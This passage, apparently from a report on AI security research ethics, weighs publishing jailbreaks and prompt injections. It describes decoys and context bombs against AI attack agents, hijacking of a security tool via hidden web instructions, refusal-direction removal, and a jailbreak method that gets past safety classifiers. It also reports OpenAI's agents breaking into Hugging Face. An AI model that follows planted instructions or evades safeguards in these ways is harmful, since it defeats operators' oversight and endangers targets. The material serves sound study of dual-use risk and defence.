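Other security companies report that deception works on AI. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from Horizon3.ai, draws on a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton that compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human red-teamers. It concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, but for different reasons than it does on people. According to Tracebit, OpenAI also recommended decoy credentials at the Black Hat security conference after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reasoned that an agent will work more slowly if it is unsure whether a password is real.

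### What attackers can do in response

Attackers can try to make their agents recognise planted text. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with PentestGPT and GPT-4o, on a mix of ordinary and planted text. The table shows most of their results.

| What the attacker adds | Planted text still works | Harmless text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84% | – |
| Relevant excerpts from the CHeaT paper | 78% | 9% |
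| Similar examples of planted text | 74% | 8% |
| A simple word-based classifier | 70% | 6% |
| A classifier built on a language model | 5% | 66% |
| A warning in the agent's instructions | 1% | 94% |
| Further training of the agent's model | 11% | 49% |
| A majority vote of the detectors | 14% | 25% |

The methods that avoided most of the traps also avoided much of the ordinary text that an attacker needs. The majority vote is the best compromise, but an agent that uses it may still meet many traps. If each works 14.19% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten works is

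1 − (1 − 0.1419)^10 ≈ 78%.

Here the defender benefits from the same calculation that favours someone who repeats a jailbreak many times. The calculation assumes that the traps work independently, which is doubtful, since an agent that recognises one false log entry will probably recognise a similar one. The researchers also tested these methods on samples of text, not in complete attacks. An agent that ignores a quarter of the harmless text it finds might still break into some networks, and an attacker with thousands of targets may not mind failing to break into the rest.

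Filters work better against planted instructions, because an instruction to run a command is easier to detect than a false version number, which looks like any other. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning hijacked an AI tool made for security testers in 128 of 140 attempts, using web pages with hidden instructions. They then isolated the tool from the computer it ran on, screened the replies it received, stopped it from writing suspicious scripts and checked its inputs and outputs. None of the same 140 attempts then succeeded, and they report that under 0.1% of harmless material triggered the filters. They had designed the filters to stop these attacks, and they expect people to find new ways around them. Still, an attacker could protect a hostile agent in the same way.

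Prompt attacks can also help a model stay on its task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques*, noticed that attackers and defenders both want a model to ignore one instruction and follow another. They took existing injection methods and replaced the attacker's instruction with the user's original one. In the earlier example of the book reviews with a hidden line about a bookshop, the application would add injection-style text that repeats the user's request for a summary. Chen and colleagues report better results than earlier defences. The method would work just as well for a criminal who wanted an agent to ignore Mantis and continue its attack.

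Attackers can also have a person supervise the agent. The supervisor could notice that the agent is searching through endless folders, or restart it after a refusal and tell it to avoid the decoy. Pasquini and colleagues count this as a partial success for the defender, because supervision makes attacks slower and more expensive to run in large numbers.

### Harm to legitimate systems

Planted text affects any AI that reads it. A company's own assistant might find a context bomb while fixing a fault and stop work, or read a false log entry and report that a vulnerable server is safe. CHeaT places its text where it shouldn't disrupt normal use, such as web page comments and unused settings, but an AI tool may read those too. Tracebit suggests choosing context bombs that affect models the company doesn't use. It also argues that an assistant looking for one password is less likely to open a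 decoy than an intruder who opens every password. Neither precaution would protect an authorised security tester whose AI is meant to explore everything.

Tracebit got the idea from malware authors who aim such text at AI tools that analyse their code. It cites cases reported by the security companies Check Point and Socket. Tracebit's published collection could help these malware authors, because Tracebit has already found text that still works in a long context.

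To limit the damage, the analyst can search files for the published text or use a model with fewer restrictions on the relevant topics. It can also have a person examine any file that triggers a refusal, which makes the malware more conspicuous. An automated scanner that skips any file its model won't read would be much more vulnerable.

### Striking back and the law

Taking over an attacker's machine creates legal problems that stalling it does not. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that ethical and legal concerns limit where anyone can strike back, and they experimented only on isolated machines. Laws against unauthorised access to computers, such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally have no exception for victims of an attack. Tricking the attacker's agent into opening a connection is hardly the same as getting its owner's permission. The machine might also belong to another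 victim, since intruders often work through computers they have already compromised.

CHeaT includes a similar technique, and got all three attack tools it tested to run untrusted code without prompt injection. An attacker can reduce the damage by running the agent on an isolated machine that contains nothing valuable, so a defender might take a serious legal risk for little benefit. Endless folders, false reports and context bombs stay on the defender's own systems, which avoids most of the legal risk.

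### Refusal, obedience and dual use

Of these defences, striking back comes closest to weakening refusal, because it has to overcome the model's tendency to refuse malicious commands. Under Mia and colleagues' rule, it could count as a narrow jailbreak if it bypassed an explicit safety policy. It is also the most useful of these techniques to a criminal, who could aim it at any legitimate agent that can run commands. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning's experiments show how easily this kind of attack can succeed against an unprotected agent. Prompt injection was already public when Pasquini and colleagues released Mantis as open-source software, so the tool's uplift to attackers was mainly tested wording and a ready-made way to deliver it.

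Stalling exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions, and fake reports exploit its tendency to accept what it reads as true. Criminals could use both against a company's AI systems, but they would first need a way to put text where those systems will read it. The techniques also require little expertise, and someone who can edit a company's logs could think of adding false entries without reading a research paper.

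Context bombs provoke refusal, so the worst someone can do with them is make an AI stop, which is most harmful when that AI is guarding something. They also become more useful to defenders as developers make refusals harder to bypass. Mantis relies on prompt injection, so it becomes less useful as developers make models resistant to it.

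## The arguments for and against publication

Most of the methods described so far are public, and many came with working code. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red and Anthropic left out some details of its classifiers, but these are exceptions. Researchers who publish attacks and people who oppose publication usually both want less misuse, but they disagree about whether a published attack helps defenders more than attackers.

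The argument over publication is older than chatbot jailbreaks. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, but held back the weights of its larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers commonly report a flaw to the software's maker before telling the public. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how OpenAI's critics took their arguments from the same field. Two master's students at Brown University released their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay because he thought such models weren't dangerous. Later, when justifying the release of his own team's model, he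 accepted that it carried dangers but argued that they made openness more important.

### Why researchers publish attacks

Researchers who publish jailbreaks often argue that attackers already have equivalent methods. Arditi and colleagues, for example, say that deleting the refusal direction "marginally lowers the bar" for jailbreaking open-weight models but does not substantially change the risk of releasing them. Broomfield and colleagues similarly say that their ciphers and split prompts are no more powerful than the jailbreaks, uncensored models and fine-tuning methods that already existed.

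This argument is convincing where a method saves only money. The $200 cost of fine-tuning would have stopped few people who could run a 70-billion-parameter model. But Arditi and colleagues' method also requires less skill, because it needs no training run.

Shevlane and Dafoe reply that people who say attackers could work a method out for themselves often have states in mind, but many attackers have less talent and computing power than states. They also think researchers should decide whether to publish by asking what decision they would want the whole field to make, disregarding how likely someone else is to publish the same thing soon or how little their own paper adds to earlier ones.

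Suppose ten papers each reduce the remaining effort of an attack by a fifth. Each team can truthfully call its contribution small, but together the papers reduce the effort to 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the original. Removing a model's refusals has become easier in roughly this way, going from fine-tuning to an edit of the weights that takes little compute to a single command.

A second argument is that secrecy hides weaknesses from the people who rely on a model. Arditi and colleagues say that scientific consensus about the limits of current safeguards is crucial for policy. A regulator who mistakenly believes that refusal training protects an open-weight model might allow its release, and a company might choose a model for the same reason.

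Computer security has a long tradition of such openness. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued in 2004 that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers. Flaws in software are hard to keep secret, and programmers who learn of them can fix them. An army, by contrast, gains little by publishing the location of its land mines, because outsiders can't teach it much about them. Jailbreaks seem closer to software in both respects, since anyone who can chat with a model can look for them and outsiders have found many that developers missed.

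Researchers can reveal a weakness without explaining how to exploit it. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a study of prompt injections set off by a trigger, gives only overall success rates and includes no working attack on any named product. This warns users and regulators, but they have to trust the researchers. If the developer disputes the finding, as Anthropic did when Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, outsiders can't repeat the test to find out who is right. Withholding the method therefore works better when someone independent can test the method privately.

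Defenders also need attacks to test their defences against. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that operate a computer, states, "Credible evaluation of defenses requires realistic attacks." Broomfield and colleagues used their own attacks to test the defence that rewrites prompts in plain English. It cut the success rate of two image-based attacks on GPT-4o from 44% to 6%, while the share of harmless inputs that the model refused rose from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used alternative, cut the success rate to 7% but refused 42% of harmless inputs. Broomfield and colleagues also released about 31,000 variants of some 4,600 harmful instructions, so other researchers can run similar comparisons.

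Testers need access to the attacks, but that doesn't mean everyone does. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* describes a plan to give its attack generator and detector only to vetted researchers who ask for them. However, vetting is easiest to pass for people at well-known institutions. A strict system might have excluded Andy Arditi, who led the work on the refusal direction, and Kwon, who studied where refusal fails during prefilling, because both listed themselves as independent.

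The last argument is that, if models are going to become dangerous, it is better for researchers to discover that the models' safeguards fail while the failures still do little harm. Broomfield and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was essential to solve these problems while language models could not yet carry out harmful instructions in extremely harmful ways. Arditi and colleagues had argued in 2024 that the risk of misuse might be relatively low at the time but could soon become significant.

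This argument weakens as models become more capable. The 2025 premise no longer holds for cyberattacks, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. A published method also remains available after models improve, and if nobody has found a fix by then, early publication just means that more people know the method. Deleting the refusal direction still removes most refusals from newer open-weight models. Hosted models have benefited more from the early warnings, because developers have used known jailbreaks to train their classifiers.

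### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers can't assume that a conclusion about software flaws holds for AI. They don't argue that AI researchers should stop publishing, but propose working out separately how much a publication would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

For attackers, the first factor is called counterfactual possession, which means whether they would get the knowledge without the publication, either by discovering it themselves or by learning it from one another. The next factor is whether they could use what they read. This depends on whether they follow research, how much the paper leaves for them to supply, and how easily they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack. For example, an account of how a detector works can help someone evade it.

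Publication most helps attackers who are capable enough to use a method but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls within it depends on what researchers release. A scientific insight may help fairly expert attackers, whereas ready-made code helps people with much less skill.

Invented figures show how much this can matter. The table gives each attacker's chance of success.

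| Attackers | Number | Nothing published | Paper published | Paper and easy-to-use tool published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 1% | 2% | 30% |
| Skilled programmers | 50 | 10% | 50% | 55% |
| Expert teams | 5 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

The expected number of additional successful attackers is

Σ *n*ᵢ(*p*₁ᵢ − *p*₀ᵢ),

where *n*ᵢ is the number of attackers in group *i*, and *p*₀ᵢ and *p*₁ᵢ are their chances of success before and after publication. The paper alone adds about 30 successful attackers, mostly skilled programmers. With the tool, the increase is about 313, mostly novices. The expert teams hardly benefit in either case, so the argument that experts could manage without the paper is true here but beside the point.

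Counterfactual possession matters for defenders too, since publication adds little if they already know about a problem or would soon discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people would work on a solution, whether an effective one is possible, and how hard it would be to implement. A superficial flaw is easier to fix than one in the foundations of a system. A website's owner can fix a flaw for all visitors at once, while other fixes require millions of people to act. The greater the possible harm, the more the balance between attackers and defenders matters, whichever side it favours.

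Ordinary software flaws meet these criteria well. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers would also have found many of the flaws themselves.

Flaws in physical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003, the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out the master key to a building from one of its ordinary keys. He acknowledged that the only completely effective remedy was to stop using master keys, which would mean changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe attribute the dispute partly to different professional habits, since Blaze came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal.

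The case for publishing nuclear research in the 1960s was even weaker, because a design for a uranium centrifuge would have helped a country build a bomb but wouldn't have helped anyone build a better shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI research to favour defenders less often than software research does, because people can use AI to exploit social habits that are hard to change. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit that no software patch can fix. Detecting AI-generated material may not solve the problem. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help detect it. When they filtered Grover's articles through a detector, the ones that passed were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

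Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not consider the other benefits of publication, such as advancing science and letting outsiders see what AI laboratories are doing. A paper could therefore make security slightly worse and still be worth publishing.

### How the factors apply to jailbreaks

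Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about people using AI against society, not about attacks on AI models. Their criteria suit jailbreaks well, but their conclusion doesn't apply directly, because much depends on who controls the model.

| Question | Ordinary software flaw | Jailbreak of a hosted model | Refusal removal from an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often | Often, if it only needs new wording | Fine-tuning, yes; newer methods, less certainly |
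| Can they use it as published? | Easily, if the code is public | Easily, if the prompt is public | With some skill, or with none once others share altered models |
| Is there a full fix? | Usually | The developer can block a known technique, but similar ones may still work | No method has resisted determined retraining |
| Does the fix reach everyone? | Usually | Yes, and quickly | No, because people keep their old copies |

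The owner of a hosted model can change it for everyone, as with a website. This makes the case for publishing jailbreaks stronger than Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion about AI in general suggests. The case is still weaker than for publishing flaws in most software, because competing objectives and shallow refusal come from how developers train models, and blocking one prompt doesn't remove them.

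Refusal removal has more in common with the master keys. Publishing a new method gives the developer a reason to design the next model differently, but doesn't protect anyone from copies of the current one. The defensive benefit is mostly in informing decisions about future releases. Arditi and colleagues rely on this benefit, and it is real, but it protects no one until someone acts on the information.

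Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that large technology companies are often well placed to discover a problem themselves, which reduces the value of telling them. This argument is weaker for jailbreaks than it may seem. Leading developers employ red-teamers and can train models to attack their own systems, but many smaller companies fine-tune open-weight models or build products on them, and may depend on published research to learn that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

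Keeping a jailbreak secret is also less useful if attackers can easily find another. A patient attacker can try different wordings in a chat window without reading any research. Secrecy should matter more for methods that took considerable expertise or computing power to develop.

### The comparison with gain-of-function research

In biology, gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The controversial kind makes a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, so that scientists can learn what might evolve naturally. In 2011, two groups reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details, then supported publishing revised versions in 2012, and both papers appeared that year. The US government paused funding for some experiments of this kind from 2014 to 2017.

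Both sides used arguments that also come up in debates about jailbreaks. Supporters of publication said nature might produce such a virus anyway, and that people who monitor outbreaks or make vaccines needed to know what to look for. Critics feared somebody would copy the work or the virus would escape from a laboratory.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing pathogen research protects people less when a virus is very difficult to vaccinate against, as HIV is, because the knowledge doesn't lead to a defence. The case for publication is stronger if scientists could develop an effective treatment within a reasonable time.

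Jailbreaks of hosted models are easier to respond to than most viruses. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 within three weeks, whereas testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer. Open-weight models are more like pathogens, since nobody can recall them once they have spread.

An attacker would need a laboratory, materials and practical skill to reproduce an altered virus from a paper, but can paste a published jailbreak prompt into a chatbot in seconds. But the prompt only produces text, or actions that an agent can carry out through its tools. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon with the model's advice would still need a laboratory. A jailbreak also can't spread from person to person by itself, so its potential harm depends on the model's abilities and on what people do with them.

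Most jailbreak research finds a weakness in a product people already use, while gain-of-function research may create a new danger. The closest equivalent in AI is training a model to be as dangerous as possible, either to attack other models or to show how much harm someone could do with it. Such a model, like an altered virus, can be dangerous even if nobody publishes anything about it, because it could escape its controls or someone could steal it. OpenAI's accident in July involved models with reduced safeguards, not a published attack. Rules modelled on biosecurity would therefore best suit this kind of work, and would be excessive for a new role-play prompt.

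### Papers that teach too little

Some researchers object to jailbreak papers mainly because they are uninformative. A 2025 essay, *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, compares the field to the ImageNet competition, in which teams competed for the highest score at recognising objects in photographs. Early jailbreaks showed that changing the input could defeat refusal training. Later work introduced new approaches, such as automated search for adversarial strings and using one language model to attack another. According to the essay, most papers since then have raised the attack success rate slightly without explaining anything new. Its main example is new role-play scenarios.

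The essay suggests that jailbreak researchers follow the example of research on the buffer overflow, a software flaw in which a program writes more data into a section of memory than it can hold. After a well-known article explained how to exploit this flaw, security researchers didn't publish hundreds of papers on minor variations. The important later work found fundamentally different ways to exploit it or developed defences, such as moving parts of a program to unpredictable places in memory. The essay advises researchers not to work on new jailbreaks without a very good reason, and recommends higher standards for research on defences.

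The essay is right that success rates alone teach us little, and its distinction between a new vulnerability and a better way to exploit an old one is useful. The work on shallow refusal and the work on the refusal direction would both meet its standard, since each explained why many attacks succeed. The essay cites researchers' continued use of the original automated search to test robustness, rather than its slightly better successors, as evidence that small improvements don't matter much.

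However, researchers can learn something important by repeating an old attack. Struppek and colleagues' study of prefilling and Hossain and colleagues' study of tamper-resistant training both used existing attacks, yet they showed how poorly current safeguards withstood them. A rule that accepted only new vulnerabilities would discourage both kinds of study. The essay describes jailbreaks as an evaluation tool, which leaves room for such work if its purpose is to test how well a safeguard works.

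A paper can also be neither informative nor dangerous. If a new prompt succeeds 5 percentage points more often on models that were already vulnerable, the scientific benefit and the added help to attackers may both be negligible. The harder cases are papers and tools that make an old attack much cheaper or easier. The tool that reduced refusal removal to one command explained nothing new about refusal, but it let people use the method who couldn't have before. Scientific value and practical danger therefore need to be assessed separately.

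### Whether a defensive purpose changes anything

Researchers often justify research on attacks by its intended use. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed research on language models that carry out hacking tasks and found that most of the papers discussed ethics. The main reasons given for the work were to make security testing more widely available and to prepare defenders for attackers who use AI.

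These are good reasons for doing the research, but they don't limit what readers can do with it. *SIR* (2026) describes an automated method for finding prompt injections that work on agents operating a computer. The method learns from failed attempts and produces general principles in plain language that testers can reuse on other tasks and models. *SIR* acknowledges in its ethics statement that attackers could reuse them too, so publishing attack principles may help adversaries even when the purpose is defensive, and that running the experiments in a controlled environment doesn't remove this risk.

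Papers that propose a defence can also help attackers. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is based on the observation that a disguised request must still contain the harmful task in some form. The system converts a request into a structured summary, rebuilds the request from the summary alone, and compares the result with the original. If important details are missing, it blocks the request as suspicious. For example, a reader might hide a question about the end of a novel in a complicated word puzzle. If the rebuilt request left out a step of the puzzle, the system would detect the mismatch and block the request. A separate check looks for harmful intent in the original wording.

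DoubtProbe cut the average attack success rate on Qwen2.5-72B from 23.7% to 3.3%, while blocking about 2% of harmless requests. It was much less effective against a well-known family of role-play prompts, whose success rate fell from 42.8% to 24.9%. These prompts read as coherent text, so summarising and rebuilding them may remove little of their content.

Yin and colleagues admit that a clearer account of where defences fail may help future attackers, which they call a residual dual-use risk. An attacker could learn from their results which kinds of prompt to concentrate on. They also published the code and the full instructions for each part of the system, so attackers could screen their prompts privately, as they could with a leaked safeguard classifier. Yin and colleagues removed some harmful details from the model answers they released. They believe that the defensive value of their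 work outweighs the risk, but they measure neither.

By contrast, Du and colleagues claimed that their defence, Snare, would not expand attackers' capabilities. In the ethics statement of an earlier version of their paper, titled *TrapSuffix*, they also said they had released no new tools that would make misuse easier than public knowledge already did.

Their results don't fully support this. Defending Qwen made the strings found on it about twice as effective against Yi-1.5-9B, which raised their average success rate across four other open models from 10.0% to 14.5%, even though the average for the three besides Yi fell from 5.0% to 2.3%. For strings found on the other two defended models, the four-model average fell from 20.8% to 8.0% and from 16.0% to 7.8%.

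Du and colleagues also extended an existing attack program to work on Qwen models, which it had not supported, and put the details in their code repository. This is a small new attack capability. Neither result is likely to matter much in practice, since Qwen and Yi are open-weight models and an attacker could remove their refusals. The claim that the work adds nothing is still too strong. Yin and colleagues' statement is more accurate, but that doesn't mean their paper is more dangerous.

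Whether a paper presents an attack or a defence also doesn't predict how cautiously it will be released. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) presents an attack that uses safety warnings to control AI agents. Its authors told the affected companies first and sent them a defence. The paper gives the defensive instructions in full but only one example from each family of attacks. Researchers will be able to request the complete attack templates after an embargo of at least 90 days. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* presents a defence, and its authors plan to release their attack examples for research use, including a new set of phishing emails. The examples all point to harmless local servers, but an attacker could presumably change the destination.

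A defensive purpose can still make a practical difference, because it may lead researchers to develop a fix alongside the attack, remove harmful answers from their data, or give defenders a head start. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly suggest that researchers put extra work into defensive tools and release those more widely than the attacks. These decisions affect who benefits from a publication, and researchers who study attacks can make them too.

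### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement concerns facts that researchers assert in ethics statements but do not measure. Arditi and colleagues call their method's uplift marginal, and *Defusing Explosive Prompts* uses the same word for the extra risk of releasing its attack templates under controls. To test such claims, researchers would have to compare what attackers can do with and without the publication, or at least see whether misuse increased afterwards. The results could also differ for a paper, its code and a finished tool.

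Supporters of publication also assume that it leads to repairs. If developers usually fix what researchers reveal, safer models may justify a short period of greater risk. But if a weakness survives from one generation of models to the next, attackers have more time to use it. We would need to check this assumption separately for hosted and open-weight models, and for individual prompts and the weaknesses behind them.

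Withholding only the most dangerous jailbreaks requires a reliable way to identify them. This is difficult when legitimate security work and an attack involve the same request, or when a researcher and a developer disagree about whether an answer gives meaningful help. A broad rule could stop ordinary testing, while a narrow one could miss a serious jailbreak that looks routine.

The case for withholding also depends on whether developers respond to private reports. The embargo in *Voluntary Servitude* is based on the assumption that companies will use the time to protect their agents. If they do, researchers can delay publication with little harm to users. If companies ignore reports or dispute them indefinitely, users remain exposed without knowing it, and publication may be the only way to make a developer act.

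## How much a published method helps an attacker

Researchers who say that publishing a jailbreak gives attackers little extra help could mean that the model isn't much use to someone planning harm, that the jailbreak unlocks little that people can't get elsewhere, or that attackers already have jailbreaks that work as well. Several trials have measured how much models help, and a few studies have measured how useful jailbroken answers are. The effect of publication is much harder to measure, so for now we mostly have to infer it.

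Let *b* be an attacker's chance of success without jailbreaking the model in question, using search engines, open-weight models and anything else available. Let *j* be their chance with the jailbroken model. If *q*₀ is the chance that they would have a working jailbreak without the publication, and *q*₁ the chance with it, the publication's uplift is

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × (*j* − *b*).

Suppose an attacker would succeed 5% of the time without the model and 15% of the time with a version that never refuses, so the model can add 10 percentage points. If the jailbreak makes the model's answers a little worse, the attacker might succeed 13% of the time with it, so the jailbreak adds 8 points. If publication raises the attacker's chance of having a working jailbreak from 60% to 90%, publication adds 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points. Publication would add nothing if the attacker could do equally well with an altered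 open-weight model, because the attacker's chance of success without the jailbreak would then already be 13%.

### What the model adds

The largest public laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found no clear benefit to novices from using language models, but it could easily have missed one. Its 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested how much they could help rather than how well the participants could jailbreak them.

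Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

The interval is wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

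Other results slightly favoured people with models. In the task of growing human cells, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. They also tended to get further through the other tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the range of plausible values included no effect. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

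Participants often needed help that text doesn't give well. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The models' answers frequently included wrong genetic sequences and materials, which a novice would find hard to notice. The laboratory also supplied equipment and ingredients that a real attacker would have to obtain.

All the models in the trial date from August 2025 or earlier. Someone who worked on the trial notes, in a post published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles. By the time researchers publish an eight-week trial, developers have usually released better models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

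Novices gain much more from models when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 28% and experts without them scored 22%, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question.

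Models gave people no measurable help on one long virology task, where those with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect it supplied much of what a model would otherwise have added. The result is not very reliable, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused. Still, it illustrates how a model's uplift depends on what people can already read.

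*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, draws the same contrast between digital and physical work. It also cites evidence that current models can accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. This suggests that the wrong answers that hampered people in 2025 may now be less of an obstacle, though a novice with accurate guidance could still fail in the laboratory.

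Good answers from a model don't necessarily help an attacker more than a search engine would. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon during the study, asked people with limited scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model, and others had only a search engine. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Plans written with the model sometimes matched expert-level instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material advantage over the search engine only for radiological attacks.

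The AI developer Reflection ran a smaller planning trial before releasing its model Beam, to see whether Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. This comparison is useful for deciding whether to release a model, because attackers already have Kimi K3. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. This conclusion is stronger than the trial can support, because the sample was small, one participant's result was a significant outlier and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

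The evidence on cyberattacks has changed quickly. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The uplift from AI tools was not statistically significant, and people who had them almost never solved the harder challenges.

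RAND's Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then compared AI agents with people in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. They concluded that the AI of April 2026 makes offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise. An agent can run a cyberattack itself, so its user no longer has to understand and carry out its advice, as someone growing cells by hand still must. The comparison doesn't directly measure how much a novice would gain by directing an agent, but it is a good reason not to rely on the earlier null result.

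### What the jailbreak adds

A jailbroken model may give worse answers than one that never refused in the first place. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this without having to judge bomb instructions. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, then jailbroke them and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is

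(original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ original accuracy,

where jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model actually answered. For example, Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. Under one attack, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, the tax was 91%, so the jailbroken model got only about 8% of its answers right.

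The loss of accuracy caused by jailbreaking varied greatly between attacks and had no clear relation to how often they succeeded. Filling the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy only slightly, as did fine-tuning. Larger models didn't consistently lose less accuracy. For most attacks, the loss was about as large for Llama 3.1 405B as for the 8-billion-parameter version.

More recent work suggests that jailbreaks now reduce a model's capabilities less than they used to. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6, when set to reason for as long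 as possible, lost only 7.7%.

The two studies differ on whether more capable models lose less performance when jailbroken, perhaps because they used different attacks. In one, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks put the question into a cipher, and Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. Even a stronger model may not be able to recover a question that another model garbled while rewriting it, which could explain the large performance loss in the largest Llama model.

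Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic and tested only its models, so we don't know whether the jailbreak tax is equally low for other developers' 2026 models. It also seems to be higher for longer tasks. In a preliminary test with an agent, some of the same jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40% in a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals. Small errors can add up over a long task. If a jailbreak lowers the chance of completing each step from 95% to 90%, the chance of completing ten steps falls from about 60% to 35%.

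An attacker also has to get past the safeguard classifiers. Zhu and colleagues tested jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology requests on three models protected by Anthropic's classifiers, which blocked most of the jailbreaks nearly every time. Some complex ciphers got through in 52% to 92% of cases, but reduced the models' accuracy by roughly a third. Another jailbreak got through in 84% of cases on two of the models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%. Only Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Davies and colleagues' 2026 method, often got through on all three models with little loss of accuracy. It searches automatically for a prefix that gets a harmful request past the classifier. It got through in 92% to 100% of cases and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

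Publishing a method like this could help an attacker much more than publishing another role-play prompt, which might work on an unprotected model but would probably fail against the classifiers. The attacker would still have to run the search, though, and a provider might notice the repeated blocked requests and ban the account.

Sometimes a jailbreak adds little or nothing, because the model would answer a plain request anyway. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants who had access to models gave no indication that safeguards had caused them difficulty. The researchers inferred this from what participants wrote, so anyone who didn't mention safeguards would count, which makes the figure less striking.

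An attacker may also be able to use an open-weight model instead. AISI has tested two contenders for the most capable open-weight model in cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In Tracebit's simulated cloud account, GLM-5.2 gained full administrator access in 64% of runs without a context bomb, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 93%. On these figures, jailbreaking Opus would raise an attacker's success rate by about 29 percentage points over using GLM-5.2. The number of runs was small, but the comparison shows why jailbreaking a hosted model helps an attacker less as open-weight models improve.

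### What publication adds

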